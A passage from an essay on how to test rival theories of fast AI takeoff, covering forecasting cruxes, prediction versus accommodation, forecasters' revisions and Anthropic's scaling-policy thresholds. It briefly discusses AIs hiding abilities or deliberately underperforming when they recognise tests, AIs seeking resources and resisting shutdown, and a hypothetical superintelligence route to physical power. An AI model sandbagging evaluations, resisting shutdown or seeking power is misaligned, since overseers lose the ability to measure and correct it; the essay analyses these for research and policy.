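| METR finds the three abilities by 2030 | 25% | 1% | 25 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
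| The computing needed for a top benchmark score falls 100-fold within a month, by 2030 | 15% | 2% | 7.5 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 10% | 2.5 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| The economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 43% | 2% | 21.5 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |

If METR did find the three abilities, the worried group would have forecast far better than the sceptics. Yet the median sceptic would only raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, because the sceptics had other reasons for a low estimate, such as the difficulty of killing everyone. An outsider could reasonably move further, by treating the result as evidence about whose judgement to trust. But the tournament found no link between short-run accuracy and views of long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open how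 far to trust the side that turns out to be right about 2030.

A good crux for takeoff may be a poor one for catastrophe, which was the study's subject. The median person in both groups said that 4% growth in the US would not change their forecast at all. Some pointed out that growth had exceeded 4% in the late 1990s, and others saw no connection with the danger from AI. But growth was close to the centre of Christiano and Yudkowsky's argument about takeoff. The 100-fold fall in computing also bears directly on takeoff, since both groups took it as a sign that AI was improving itself. Growth above 15% separates the groups even better, but a negative answer would not come until 2070.

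The two groups may have been disagreeing about takeoff without calling it that. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Most of the sceptics therefore seem to expect AI to be better than people at nearly everything for centuries before it displaces them. Rosenberg and colleagues had only a preliminary explanation for this.

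### What divides *AI 2027* from *AI as Normal Technology*

When the forecasters behind *AI 2027* met Narayanan and Kapoor's camp in 2025, they looked for near-term disagreements and found none. In an essay that November, Kapoor and colleagues explained that both camps expect that when AI takes over part of AI research, the remaining parts will become the bottleneck and progress will speed up only modestly. Both also think AI will spread gradually through the economy until strong AGI exists. A few years of modest acceleration and slow adoption would therefore fit either view.

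The two camps agree about some things in the near future but disagree about the same things later on. Both can imagine AI still failing to book a flight in 2029, but the *AI 2027* forecasters think such failures will probably be gone within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to last much longer. The camps would give different answers if asked about 2035 instead, but testing those answers would mean waiting six more years.

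Both camps also accept that AI does better on benchmarks than in real work, but they disagree about how much better, and people could measure that sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor think the gap is very large, while *AI 2027* treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. One could wait until AI beats experts on a programming benchmark and then measure what share of a company's ordinary programming tasks it completes without correction. Both camps could forecast that share today, and the difference between their forecasts would follow directly from their theories.

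Narayanan and Kapoor are working on something similar. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe plans to turn their agent leaderboard into a system that detects when AI crosses the ability thresholds they consider necessary, but not always sufficient, for large effects in particular fields. They say that crossing these thresholds would test their claims about slow adoption much more severely. If adoption still took many years after that, it would support the claims, but adoption within months would count heavily against them.

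A shared crux has been harder to find. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, considers it crucial whether AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor say their cruxes are quite different from his, because they think the limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. But they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement. Narayanan may have named another crux. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment. That test has a date, but people could still disagree about what counts as "fairly general".

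### How these tests go wrong

The most common failure is that both sides extend the same trend, so the result favours neither. Kapoor and colleagues agreed that AI might match human experts by 2027 or 2028 even on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The best AI scored about 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports a score of 62.7% on the standard setup. Such a large rise within six months could have been evidence about sudden jumps, but the joint essay had called success only "possible" and gave no probability.

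Conditional questions can get around this problem. For example, theorists could say how fast they expect progress to be in the year after AI takes over all AI research at some company. The *AI 2027* forecasters and Narayanan and Kapoor should give very different answers, and comparing them would at least show where the theories disagree. But if the condition is never met, the forecasts can't be tested.

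A question's wording can also miss what the people disagreeing care about. Christiano put 4% on an AI solving the "hardest" olympiad problem, which he defined mainly by its position in the exam. A reader pointed out that a suitable program could prove the third problem of 2005 in one line, however hard people found it. The GPT-6 Astra result raises a similar difficulty, because the same model scored 99.9% on a setup that used features designed by OpenAI. People who had bet on "human-level performance" would now be arguing about which setup counted.

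Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion has the same weakness. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donating costs the donor money, but most donors probably wouldn't say they had acted against their interests. Whether the prediction has failed depends on what counts as acting against one's self-interest, and the prediction didn't include a definition.

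Disputants can catch some of these problems before they settle the wording by each trying to invent an outcome that satisfies the words but not the intention, and then agreeing on how to score it. Asking the question in several ways also helps. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups thought it important whether AIs tend to seek resources and resist shutdown whatever their goals. A question that required four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this changed nobody's median forecast, partly because it looked easy to satisfy. The METR question addressed much of the same issue and was the best crux in the study.

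Nobody can collect on a bet after the world ends. Christiano offered Yudkowsky a bet on whether the economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Yudkowsky would have won once four such years no longer looked possible, for example if the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted that this was unsatisfying, because the payment would come just before the end of the world.

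The usual remedy is to pay the believer in doom first. Suppose a doubter gives the believer $100 now, and the believer promises to return $200 in 2040 if the world still exists. Ignoring interest and inflation, the believer expects to gain if they put the chance of survival below half, and the doubter expects to gain if they put it above half. However, the doubter has to trust the believer to save the money, and the bet tests belief in doom, not belief in fast takeoff. Scoring forecasts in bits avoids the payment problem, provided that some of the questions resolve before the world ends.

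Finally, people who choose their own questions tend to choose comfortable ones. This need not be deliberate. A theorist naturally thinks first of predictions they are sure of, and their opponent is often sure of them too. Rosenberg and colleagues reduced the problem by separating who proposed the questions from how they were chosen. Anyone could suggest a question, and the organisers had participants spend about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising. They then asked for about an hour's work on four, and ranked all of them by how much the answers would change people's forecasts. They have published a calculator for this ranking and invited readers to find better cruxes than theirs.

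## Telling a fair revision from an evasive one

Once the answers to the agreed questions are known, at least one side usually has to revise its theory. Every lasting theory has changed in this way, and a theorist who never revised anything would be learning nothing. But people can also revise a theory after each failure just enough to keep it from being wrong.

In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory of gravity. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. Le Verrier's calculations told observers where to point a telescope, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Chemists who thought burning things give off a substance called phlogiston had a similar problem, because some things gain weight as they burn. One proposal was that phlogiston has negative weight. That removed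 the contradiction, but it gave chemists nothing new to look for, and it fitted badly with the many things that get lighter as they burn.

### Lakatos's test

The philosopher Imre Lakatos turned this difference into a test. He thought of a theory as a "hard core" of claims that its supporters won't give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he called a series of revisions theoretically progressive if each one predicts some new and unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if researchers then find those facts. The better of two rival programmes is the one that leads to more such discoveries over the long run.

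In Yudkowsky's theory of takeoff, the belief in a sudden threshold is the core, and the assumption about regulation is part of the belt. He could respond to the investment boom by dropping that assumption. By Lakatos's test, this would be progress only if the revised theory made a new prediction that came true. For example, it might predict which industries AI will transform before it crosses the threshold.

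The test has no deadline, though. In 1930 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed an unseen particle, later named the neutrino, to explain why energy seemed to go missing in radioactive decay. Physicists did not detect one until 1956. A critic who called the proposal an evasion in 1940 would have been wrong, though the complaint would have been reasonable. Saying that a revision hasn't led to anything yet, and how long it has been, is safer than calling it evasive.

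### Why fitting a known result earns less credit

Accommodation, which means fitting a theory to a known result, seems less impressive than predicting the result. Philosophers have argued about this since the nineteenth century, when John Stuart Mill wrote that successful predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar". But data can support a claim that someone built from them. Mayo's example is the average test score of a class, which is bound to fit the scores because it is calculated from them. The scores are still excellent evidence for the average.

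Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the problem to overfitting, or treating accidental quirks in the data as part of the pattern. They imagine two scientists, Penny and Annie, who end up with the same data. Penny proposes her theory after seeing only the first part, and it predicts the rest accurately. Annie sees all the data and then proposes a theory that fits. If we can't examine the theories, Penny's success is a reason to trust hers more, because a theory that had overfitted the first part would probably have failed on the second. If we can examine both, we can check for overfitting directly, and it no longer matters what each scientist had seen before proposing her theory. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation, or fitting a theory to data already seen, is a bad method only when nothing guards against overfitting.

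One way to check is the Akaike information criterion, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

The number of adjustable numbers in the model is k, and the logarithm is natural. Each extra number has to make the data about 2.7 times as probable to be worth adding, so a theorist who rescues a trend by adding two numbers has to make the data about seven times as probable. The criterion can be misleading when errors persist from one measurement to the next, as they did with the Bitcoin prices.

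A successful prediction also gives a theory little support when the pattern is obvious. Suppose someone correctly calls 99 coin tosses in advance. We would trust their call of the hundredth much more than a call by someone who had watched the first 99 tosses before predicting. But the philosopher Marc Lange points out that if the tosses had simply alternated between heads and tails, we would trust both calls about equally. A steady trend in AI progress resembles the alternating tosses, so correctly predicting that it will continue gives little support to any theory of takeoff.

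Probability also shows how much credit a revised theory deserves. Suppose a theory about the invented question with five possible outcomes comes in five versions. Each version puts 70% on a different outcome and 7.5% on each of the others, and the theorist initially finds all five versions equally plausible. The theory as a whole then gives every outcome a 20% chance. If the third outcome occurs, the probability of the version that favoured it rises from 20% to 70%, and the theory now gives the third outcome a 51% chance next time.

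This revision counts as learning because the theory now constrains its predictions more, so a failed prediction would count more against it. But the theory's likelihood for the first result is still 20%. A theorist who later cited the successful version and claimed 70% would overstate the evidence by a factor of 3.5, or 1.8 bits.

### How beliefs survive failure

The philosopher Maarten Boudry has studied beliefs that survive almost any evidence, partly with his colleague Johan Braeckman. In *Here be Dragons* (2011), Boudry uses "immunizing strategy" for an argument that people bring in from outside to protect a belief. He calls protection built into the belief itself an "epistemic defense mechanism".

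Some believers retreat to a weaker claim. When Christ did not appear in 1873–74, Jehovah's Witnesses argued that he had come as an invisible spirit. Others infer a hidden cause only after seeing the result. One water diviner left his failures out of his success rate, saying his powers hadn't been working at the time. Some parapsychologists have claimed that a sceptic in the room suppresses psychic powers. Conspiracy theorists treat missing evidence as proof of a cover-up. Some alternative therapists reject the rules of the argument, saying that every patient is too unusual for a clinical trial to mean anything.

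Arguments about takeoff can take the same forms as a conspiracy theorist's. If nobody catches AIs hiding their abilities, a believer can say that the AIs hid them well. But an AI really could hide its abilities, and researchers can look for signs of this, for example by comparing how it behaves when it can tell it is being tested and when it can't. Boudry accepts that scientists protect their theories too, and that there is often no clear point at which this becomes illegitimate. So an argument of this form needs closer examination, but its form doesn't show that the claim is false.

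The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts about politics and economics for almost 20 years and studied what experts do when their forecasts fail. *Expert Political Judgment* describes how each participant divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock also went back to experts after the events. Those who had been 80% confident had been right only about half the time.

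Many experts whose forecasts failed had an explanation. CXO Advisory, summarising Tetlock's later book, lists three: the outcome almost happened, the timing was off, or the forecaster had bad luck. The book also describes experts who said that the conditions for their forecast were never met, that an outside shock intervened, that politics is too unpredictable to forecast, or that they had made "the right mistake" by erring on the safe side. This last explanation is tempting for anyone who warns of a fast takeoff that doesn't come, but while it may justify giving the warning, it doesn't justify the probability they assigned.

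Any of these excuses can be true. One failed forecast at 80% confidence may well be bad luck. But if a forecaster makes ten independent forecasts at 80%, the chance that five or more will fail is only about 3%.

Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts with a strong need for closure and simplicity were especially likely to say that they had almost been right. Experts also tended to dismiss suggestions that they had almost been wrong. Those who relied heavily on such defences changed their confidence less after a failure. The results are averages for political experts, so they can't show whether a particular excuse about AI is a good one. They do suggest asking anyone who takes credit for near misses whether they also mark themselves down for narrow successes.

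### Signs a reader can check

A reader with two dated statements by the same theorist can look for five signs of evasion. Each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | How to check it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The theorist changes the claim without saying so | See whether the later statement mentions the earlier one | Critics had misread the earlier claim |
| The claim comes back in vaguer words | List what each version rules out | The evidence showed that the old precision was unjustified |
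| Confidence stays the same after a failure | Compare the probabilities before and after | Rival theories had given the result about the same probability |
| The theorist cites one kind of evidence only when it helps | Find a similar result that went the other way | There is an independent reason to distrust one of the results |
| The theorist names no result that would lower their confidence | Ask for one, with a date | Any real test is a long way off |

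The eclipse observations of 1919 show how someone can fairly set aside an unwelcome result. One set of photographs from Brazil seemed to contradict Einstein's prediction, and the astronomers discarded it. They had a separate reason to distrust it, because the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror in the instrument. Mayo defends their decision, but the philosopher Robert Hudson has questioned the quality of the evidence about the mirror.

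### Yudkowsky on language models

GPT-3, released in 2020, could handle a wide range of text problems. In September 2021, Yudkowsky explained how it fitted his theory that a core of general intelligence unlocks many fields at once. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he says that GPT-3 has "a weirdly shallow kind of generality" and is less deeply general than a chimpanzee. He argues that gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, can memorise shallow patterns from more data than any animal could process, so an AI can cover many fields while remaining fairly stupid. He grants that this brings AI slightly closer to the path Christiano describes. But he still thinks that deep generality exists and that developers may find it before the shallow kind has doubled the economy.

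With this revision, Yudkowsky concedes something to Christiano and explains why GPT-3 had not transformed society. But he gives no test for depth. Someone who shared his view could call GPT-6 Astra's skill at unfamiliar puzzle games deep or shallow, and nothing in the 2021 discussion shows which is right. Unless someone specifies what a shallow system can't do, the distinction is compatible with any result.

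Yudkowsky also treats jumps and smooth progress differently. He cites AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, as a small technical advance that broke the trend. But he thinks people can always find a smooth record in hindsight. AlphaGo is a fair answer to the claim that small advances always have small effects, because one counterexample refutes it. To argue that jumps are common, he would have to count the smooth cases too.

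Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares explain new evidence only after the fact. This complaint reasonably describes Yudkowsky's distinction between shallow and deep generality, at least in the form he gave it in 2021. He did, however, credit Amodei rather than himself with predicting GPT-3.

### Gradualists on AlphaGo and GPT-3

Yudkowsky makes a similar charge against gradualists. In 2021 he wrote that, judging by their earlier writing, AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero had surprised people who thought like Hanson, and that they could always deny the surprise later.

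AlphaGo had surprised Yudkowsky too. In 2017 he admitted that he hadn't predicted it and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress, but he said that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's view than his own was. An error in that direction can still favour his view over Hanson's. If he had given such fast progress a 10% chance and Hanson had given it 2%, the result would have shifted the odds fivefold towards Yudkowsky. Neither man gave numbers beforehand, so we can't tell how large the shift should be.

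Hanson's version of gradualism has held up poorly. He thought the first AIs would be copies of human brains running on computers. Astral Codex Ten points out that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, and that Christiano is now the main defender of gradualism. Christiano isn't responsible for Hanson's forecasts, but anyone who says that gradualists were right all along should specify which ones. A four-year transition would support Christiano and count against Hanson, who expected decades.

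A gradualist can also choose a measure of progress after the event. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. At first this leads only to minor papers, but then the AI's IQ goes from 66 to 200 in a single year and society is transformed. Someone who later found the right measure could show that progress had been steady. To make this a prediction, the gradualist would have to name the measure beforehand.

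Both sides choose their historical comparisons selectively. Yudkowsky often cites Bitcoin, nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers, while Christiano prefers chess programs, ships and the Industrial Revolution. It would be fairer to agree on a rule for choosing cases, such as including every technology in a standard history book, and then count the sudden jumps in progress.

Christiano put a limit on the jumps his theory allows. In 2021 he said it wouldn't surprise him much if a technology that received $1 billion a year in investment suddenly began earning $1 billion a year, but he said it would be crazy for someone to spend $1 billion and then bring in $100 billion a year. Gradualists can excuse a surprise in a neglected field by pointing out that few people had invested in it. Christiano's limit makes that excuse testable because it rules out jumps that are very large compared with the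 investment behind them. He also named observations that he counts in Yudkowsky's favour, such as papers reporting surprisingly large improvements and companies failing to invest in larger models.

OpenAI and Anthropic haven't broken this limit, since their large revenues followed very large investments. But Yudkowsky's theory allows that too, so it is hardly evidence for Christiano's.

### The *AI 2027* authors' medians

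The *AI 2027* forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. Their first model's median date for a superhuman coder was 2027. Corrections made that date look less likely, and by November 2025 three of the forecasters had medians between 2030 and 2035 for strong AGI, a more demanding milestone. In early 2026 the forecasters moved their dates earlier.

A forecast date that keeps moving later can come from an unchanged belief, even though it looks suspicious. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 15% chance of happening in any year if it hasn't happened yet. Their median date is always about 4.3 years away, so it moves two years later after two years without the event. The forecaster still loses credibility with each year that passes without the event. If a rival had given it only a 2% chance each year, five years without it would roughly double the odds in the rival's favor.

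The authors show most of the signs of a fair revision. They announced their revisions, gave numbers and lowered their confidence in 2027 when they found mistakes. Moving the dates earlier is also hard to explain as evasion, because it means they could be proved wrong sooner.

Fitting their model to the data does less to support it. The philosopher John Worrall argues that if we use data to set an adjustable number in a theory, the data support the resulting version only if we have independent support for the theory. METR's measurements can set the doubling time in a superexponential model, but this gives no reason to prefer a superexponential curve. That reason has to come from the argument about long tasks, or from later measurements that other curves would have predicted wrongly.

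The *AI 2027* team also graded its own scenario. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, defends the unusual view that data a theory was built to accommodate can be more trustworthy than data it predicted, because scientists who have made a prediction may be tempted to manipulate the data to make it come true. Nobody has shown that the *AI 2027* team manipulated data, and it graded AI progress as slower than it had predicted. Still, outside graders would remove the doubt about self-grading.

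If 2027 ends without a superhuman coder, the forecasters may say that only the timing was off. That would be a fair defence of their theory of takeoff, which describes what happens after AI automates research and so would still be untested. It wouldn't excuse their timelines forecast, which was entirely about timing.

### Sceptics and the bar for real intelligence

People who doubt that AI is near human level have revised their views as well. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, won a game against the world champion in 1996. Hofstadter then said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

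Hofstadter said openly that he had changed his mind about chess, and his new view implied something anyone could check, that Deep Blue would be useless at other tasks. This proved correct, so he had learned something about chess and was not just moving the goalposts, as people often accuse sceptics of doing whenever AI succeeds.

The same revision is harder to defend when one system succeeds at many tasks. A sceptic who says after each success that the task never required real intelligence is making the same move as Yudkowsky if he calls each new ability shallow. The best response to either is to ask which tasks do require it. The psychologist Gary Marcus answered that question in 2022 by offering Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on five things he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029, including following the plot of a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. If AI can do them by then, Marcus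 could still argue that it lacks real intelligence, but everyone could see that he had changed his standard.

Sceptics sometimes have a good reason to discount a success. For example, if a benchmark's questions were in an AI's training data, a high score may show only that the AI remembers the answers. We can test whether a sceptic is being fair by seeing if they also discount a low score when someone finds mistakes in the questions.

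Hofstadter changed his mind again in 2023, when he said that language models had overturned some of his central beliefs about AI. He had been dismissive of the models a year before.

### Fast progress with slow adoption

The claim that society will change slowly even if AI improves quickly was central to Narayanan and Kapoor's theory from the beginning, so it isn't a revision, even though it can sound like an excuse for ignoring every impressive new model. They also treat disappointing models the same way.

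Evasion is easier over adoption, because people can measure it in several ways. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay discusses a survey that found 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024. They preferred to measure how much people used it, which was between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. That choice is reasonable, and they made it early. They would be evasive if that share rose sharply and they switched to another measure without saying so. They could guard against this by stating now what share, by what date, would count as fast adoption.

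Their prediction about persuasion may already need revising. They could fairly answer the experiment on charity donations by saying that giving is not against the donor's interests. But this would narrow the prediction after the result, so they should also describe an experiment that would count against the narrower prediction.

### Why the verdict doesn't need a motive

Even several of the signs together rarely justify concluding that the theorist is being dishonest. A theory can be flexible because its author is avoiding defeat, is honestly uncertain, or hasn't finished the work. Any of these could explain the lack of a test for deep generality.

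Boudry warns that immunizing strategies, despite the name, need not involve much conscious planning. A convenient excuse may follow so naturally from a belief that nobody has to invent it. People also find it hard to remember what they expected before they learned the result. One reason Christiano gave for betting with Yudkowsky was that it would correct for his own hindsight bias.

A theorist's motive doesn't change the theory's score. Suppose three theorists each give all five outcomes of a question a 20% chance. One wants to avoid being wrong, one has no idea, and one is still working out the details. If the first outcome occurs, a rival who gave it 70% gains on each of them by a factor of 3.5. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin similarly argues, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that a theorist's hopes and intentions don't affect the theory's standing in the way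 some accounts of prediction require.

Honesty does matter when we have to take someone's word for what they did. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, discuss a scientist who pretends to have predicted results that she already had. We object because she is claiming more support for her theory than it has. If a forecaster similarly hid a revision, readers would have good reason to check the rest of the forecaster's work, including any omitted results. Dated statements and published code let readers do this without guessing at anyone's character.

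Critics can also supply the missing predictions. They could propose that an AI has deep generality if it learns an unfamiliar job as quickly as a person does, or if it makes discoveries in a field that was absent from its training data. They could then work out what Yudkowsky's theory predicts under each definition and ask him which one he accepts. The theory becomes easier to test if he accepts one or offers a better one. If he does neither, it remains as flexible as before, so it should get little credit for whatever happens next.

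## What to do when the decisive test comes too late

A theory can make clear predictions, do well on those tested so far, and still have a central claim that can be checked only during a takeoff. Governments and companies have to decide what to do before then. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general form of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

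People who doubt that takeoff will be fast face this dilemma too. Two of these doubters worked on the report, Kapoor as one of its writers and Narayanan as a senior adviser. But a fast takeoff would make the dilemma much worse, because the outcome might come only weeks after the first clear evidence.

### Testing the parts

When nobody can safely test a whole theory, people can often test its parts. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes how physicists in Chicago started the first man-made nuclear chain reaction in December 1942. Enrico Fermi had calculated that their pile of uranium and graphite bricks would sustain a reaction once it had 57 layers. With the last layer in place, the team slowly pulled out a rod that absorbed neutrons. At each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Before the final step Fermi announced that this time it would keep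 climbing, and it did, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down. In a pile 0.6% more reactive, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Extending the pattern of the earlier readings would have misled Fermi, but he based his prediction on an understanding of how neutrons and uranium behave.

Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands minds that well. But his theory of fast takeoff has parts too, and he lists four assumptions behind it.

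| Premise | Can people examine it before a takeoff? |
|---|---|
| AI can make major gains by doing better computer science than its inventors | Yes. Researchers can compare the algorithms that AI and people discover |
| AI can make large gains using computing power that it already has or can quickly rent | Partly. Researchers can hold computing power fixed and measure progress, but only with the AI of the day |
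| AI can keep reinvesting its gains until it far surpasses people | No. Researchers can measure the early rounds, but later ones may go differently |
| AI can turn that advantage into great power over the physical world, starting from existing technology | Partly. People can test particular routes, but not ones that only a superintelligence would think of |

Estimates from growth models are relevant to the first two premises, and they fall on both sides of the threshold for an explosion. AI progress has also partly tested the fourth premise. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that learns to predict the structure of proteins, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, and uses them to build molecular factories. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since become very good at predicting protein structures, but nobody has built molecular factories. This doesn't refute the premise, because AlphaFold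 is not a superintelligence, but it shows that predicting structures was not the only hard step on that route.

Yudkowsky bases the third premise largely on evolution. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought our ancestors little benefit, a mutation that made brains more efficient should have led to smaller brains that did the same work. Instead, brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests that extra thinking remained useful. Researchers can check this argument against fossils, but fossils provide no evidence about minds beyond the human level. Yudkowsky also accepts that evolution, human engineers and AI almost certainly face different difficulties in improving a mind.

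He also makes a prediction that people could check sooner. He expects a self-improving AI either to stall without outside help or to improve explosively, with perhaps only a narrow range of ability in which it improves slowly and steadily. If AI did all AI research for several years and progress stayed steady, that would count heavily against his theory. Today's AI doesn't test the prediction, because people still direct the research.

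Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the four premises probabilities of 80%, 50%, 25% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is then 5%. If experiments made the first two certain, it would rise to 12.5%. If they cut the second from 50% to 10%, it would fall to 1%. Even if the other three premises became certain, the chance would reach only 25%, the probability of the third premise, which nobody can test. Testing some of a theory's premises can therefore refute it, but can't make it more probable than a premise that nobody can test.

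### What a 5% chance justifies

Suppose this person advises a government that can choose between two precautions, and that a fast takeoff would cause $1 trillion of damage. (These numbers are also invented.)

| | Cheap precaution | Expensive precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Share of the damage it would prevent | 30% | 60% |
| Average saving if the chance of a fast takeoff is 5% | $15 billion | $30 billion |
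| Chance at which it breaks even | 3.3% | 16.7% |

At an estimated chance of 5%, the cheap precaution is worth buying and the expensive one isn't. If experiments raised the estimate to 12.5%, neither decision would change, but if they lowered it to 1%, the cheap precaution would be a waste of money. In a comment on Marcus's newsletter, a researcher who models AI risk recommends working out such thresholds first. Two people who put the chance at 4% and 14% might then find they agree about what to do.

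The government could also wait and buy the expensive precaution once it had a clear warning, since a fast takeoff would by then be almost certain. The cheap precaution would then help only if a fast takeoff came without a clear warning in time. That would have to be true of at least two thirds of fast takeoffs for the cheap precaution to be worth $10 billion, since 5% × 2/3 × $300 billion is $10 billion. Even if two people both put the chance of a fast takeoff at 5%, one who expects plenty of warning can reasonably wait, while one who expects none should buy the cheap precaution now.

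### Could any imagined disaster claim the same treatment?

The answer also depends on the damage. If a fast takeoff would cause $10 trillion of damage, the expensive precaution would be worth buying at 5% too. If the damage were large enough, even a tiny chance would justify almost any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they would give up. They also point out that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. An invasion would be a disaster too, and nobody can test for one in advance.

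One reply is that the same calculation can fairly give different answers for the two disasters. AI exists and already helps with AI research, but nobody has found aliens. If the chance of an invasion were one in a million and the other numbers stayed the same, the cheap precaution would cost $10 billion and save $300,000 on average. This reply works only if the 5% figure has some support, so anyone who asks for a precaution should say which parts of their theory have passed which tests.

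Governments also have limited budgets, so they have to compare precautions and can't fund every one that looks worthwhile on its own. If the case for spending $10 billion to prevent one disaster applied equally well to a hundred, acting on all of them would cost $1 trillion. And a precaution can do harm. Someone could imagine an untestable disaster that the precaution itself would cause, and without evidence for either disaster, a government would have no reason to act on one and ignore the other.

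The objection is much stronger against Yudkowsky's own argument that a superintelligence would probably be more powerful than we expect, because it would seek out opportunities that people don't know about. He concedes that this argument seems impossible to defeat, which would make it "insensitive to reality". He also says he doesn't know how people in a world without such opportunities could discover that there were none. But he insists that his case for a fast takeoff doesn't need the argument. A critic can hold him to this by judging the fourth premise only on routes to power that somebody can describe.

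### Thresholds fixed in advance

People can't make the decisive test happen sooner, but they can agree in advance on an earlier sign and on what they will do if they see it. Then they won't have to spend the first months of a takeoff arguing about whether it has begun.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. Roughly, an earlier version allowed Anthropic to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below certain thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold and Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place. One threshold concerns AI research. In version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) released in February, the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which means AI would have to double that pace and sustain it for a year.

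Anthropic reports its findings in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. In its May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In July, it reported that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and was not close to replacing Anthropic's research scientists and engineers.

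The threshold has two strengths. It specifies both the size of the acceleration and the period to compare it with, and it concerns the actual pace of research instead of a test score. Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognize more often when they are being tested. An AI that recognizes a test could deliberately do badly on it, but would find it much harder to hide a doubling in the pace of progress.

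Its main weakness is that Anthropic measures itself, and finding that it had crossed the threshold could seriously harm the company. Outside review helps. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic shared unpublished evidence, including results from its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. But METR still depended on Anthropic for that evidence. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi agreed with releasing that model but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to judge Opus 5 reliably.

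It is also hard to show that AI caused an acceleration. The pace of progress on Epoch's index nearly doubled in 2024, when AI was doing very little AI research. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold therefore depends almost entirely on how much of the acceleration it attributes to AI. Anthropic could measure AI's contribution more directly by having randomly chosen research teams work without AI for a few weeks.

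Readers also found the wording of version 3.0 ambiguous. Anthropic explains that it could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. These are very different. Suppose that doubling research effort makes software improve 52% faster, as in the growth model with λ at 0.6, and that software accounts for half of AI progress. Doubling researchers' productivity would then speed up AI progress by only about a quarter, and doubling AI progress would take about six times the research effort. If Claude really made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they estimated, the company had passed the threshold for researchers' productivity but was still well short of doubling AI progress.

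Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1 and said this did not significantly change the policy. The clarification was useful, but Anthropic had already split its AI research threshold in two in March 2025, according to AI for Less Suffering's *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which quotes the company's announcements. Anthropic also weakened the consequences. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reports that version 3.0 dropped a pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

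None of these changes proves bad faith, and Anthropic announced its revisions openly. But a company that can change both the threshold and the response has not fully committed to either. It could commit more firmly by publishing an estimate of the acceleration with every system card, using a method fixed beforehand that an outside group could check.

### The case for resilience

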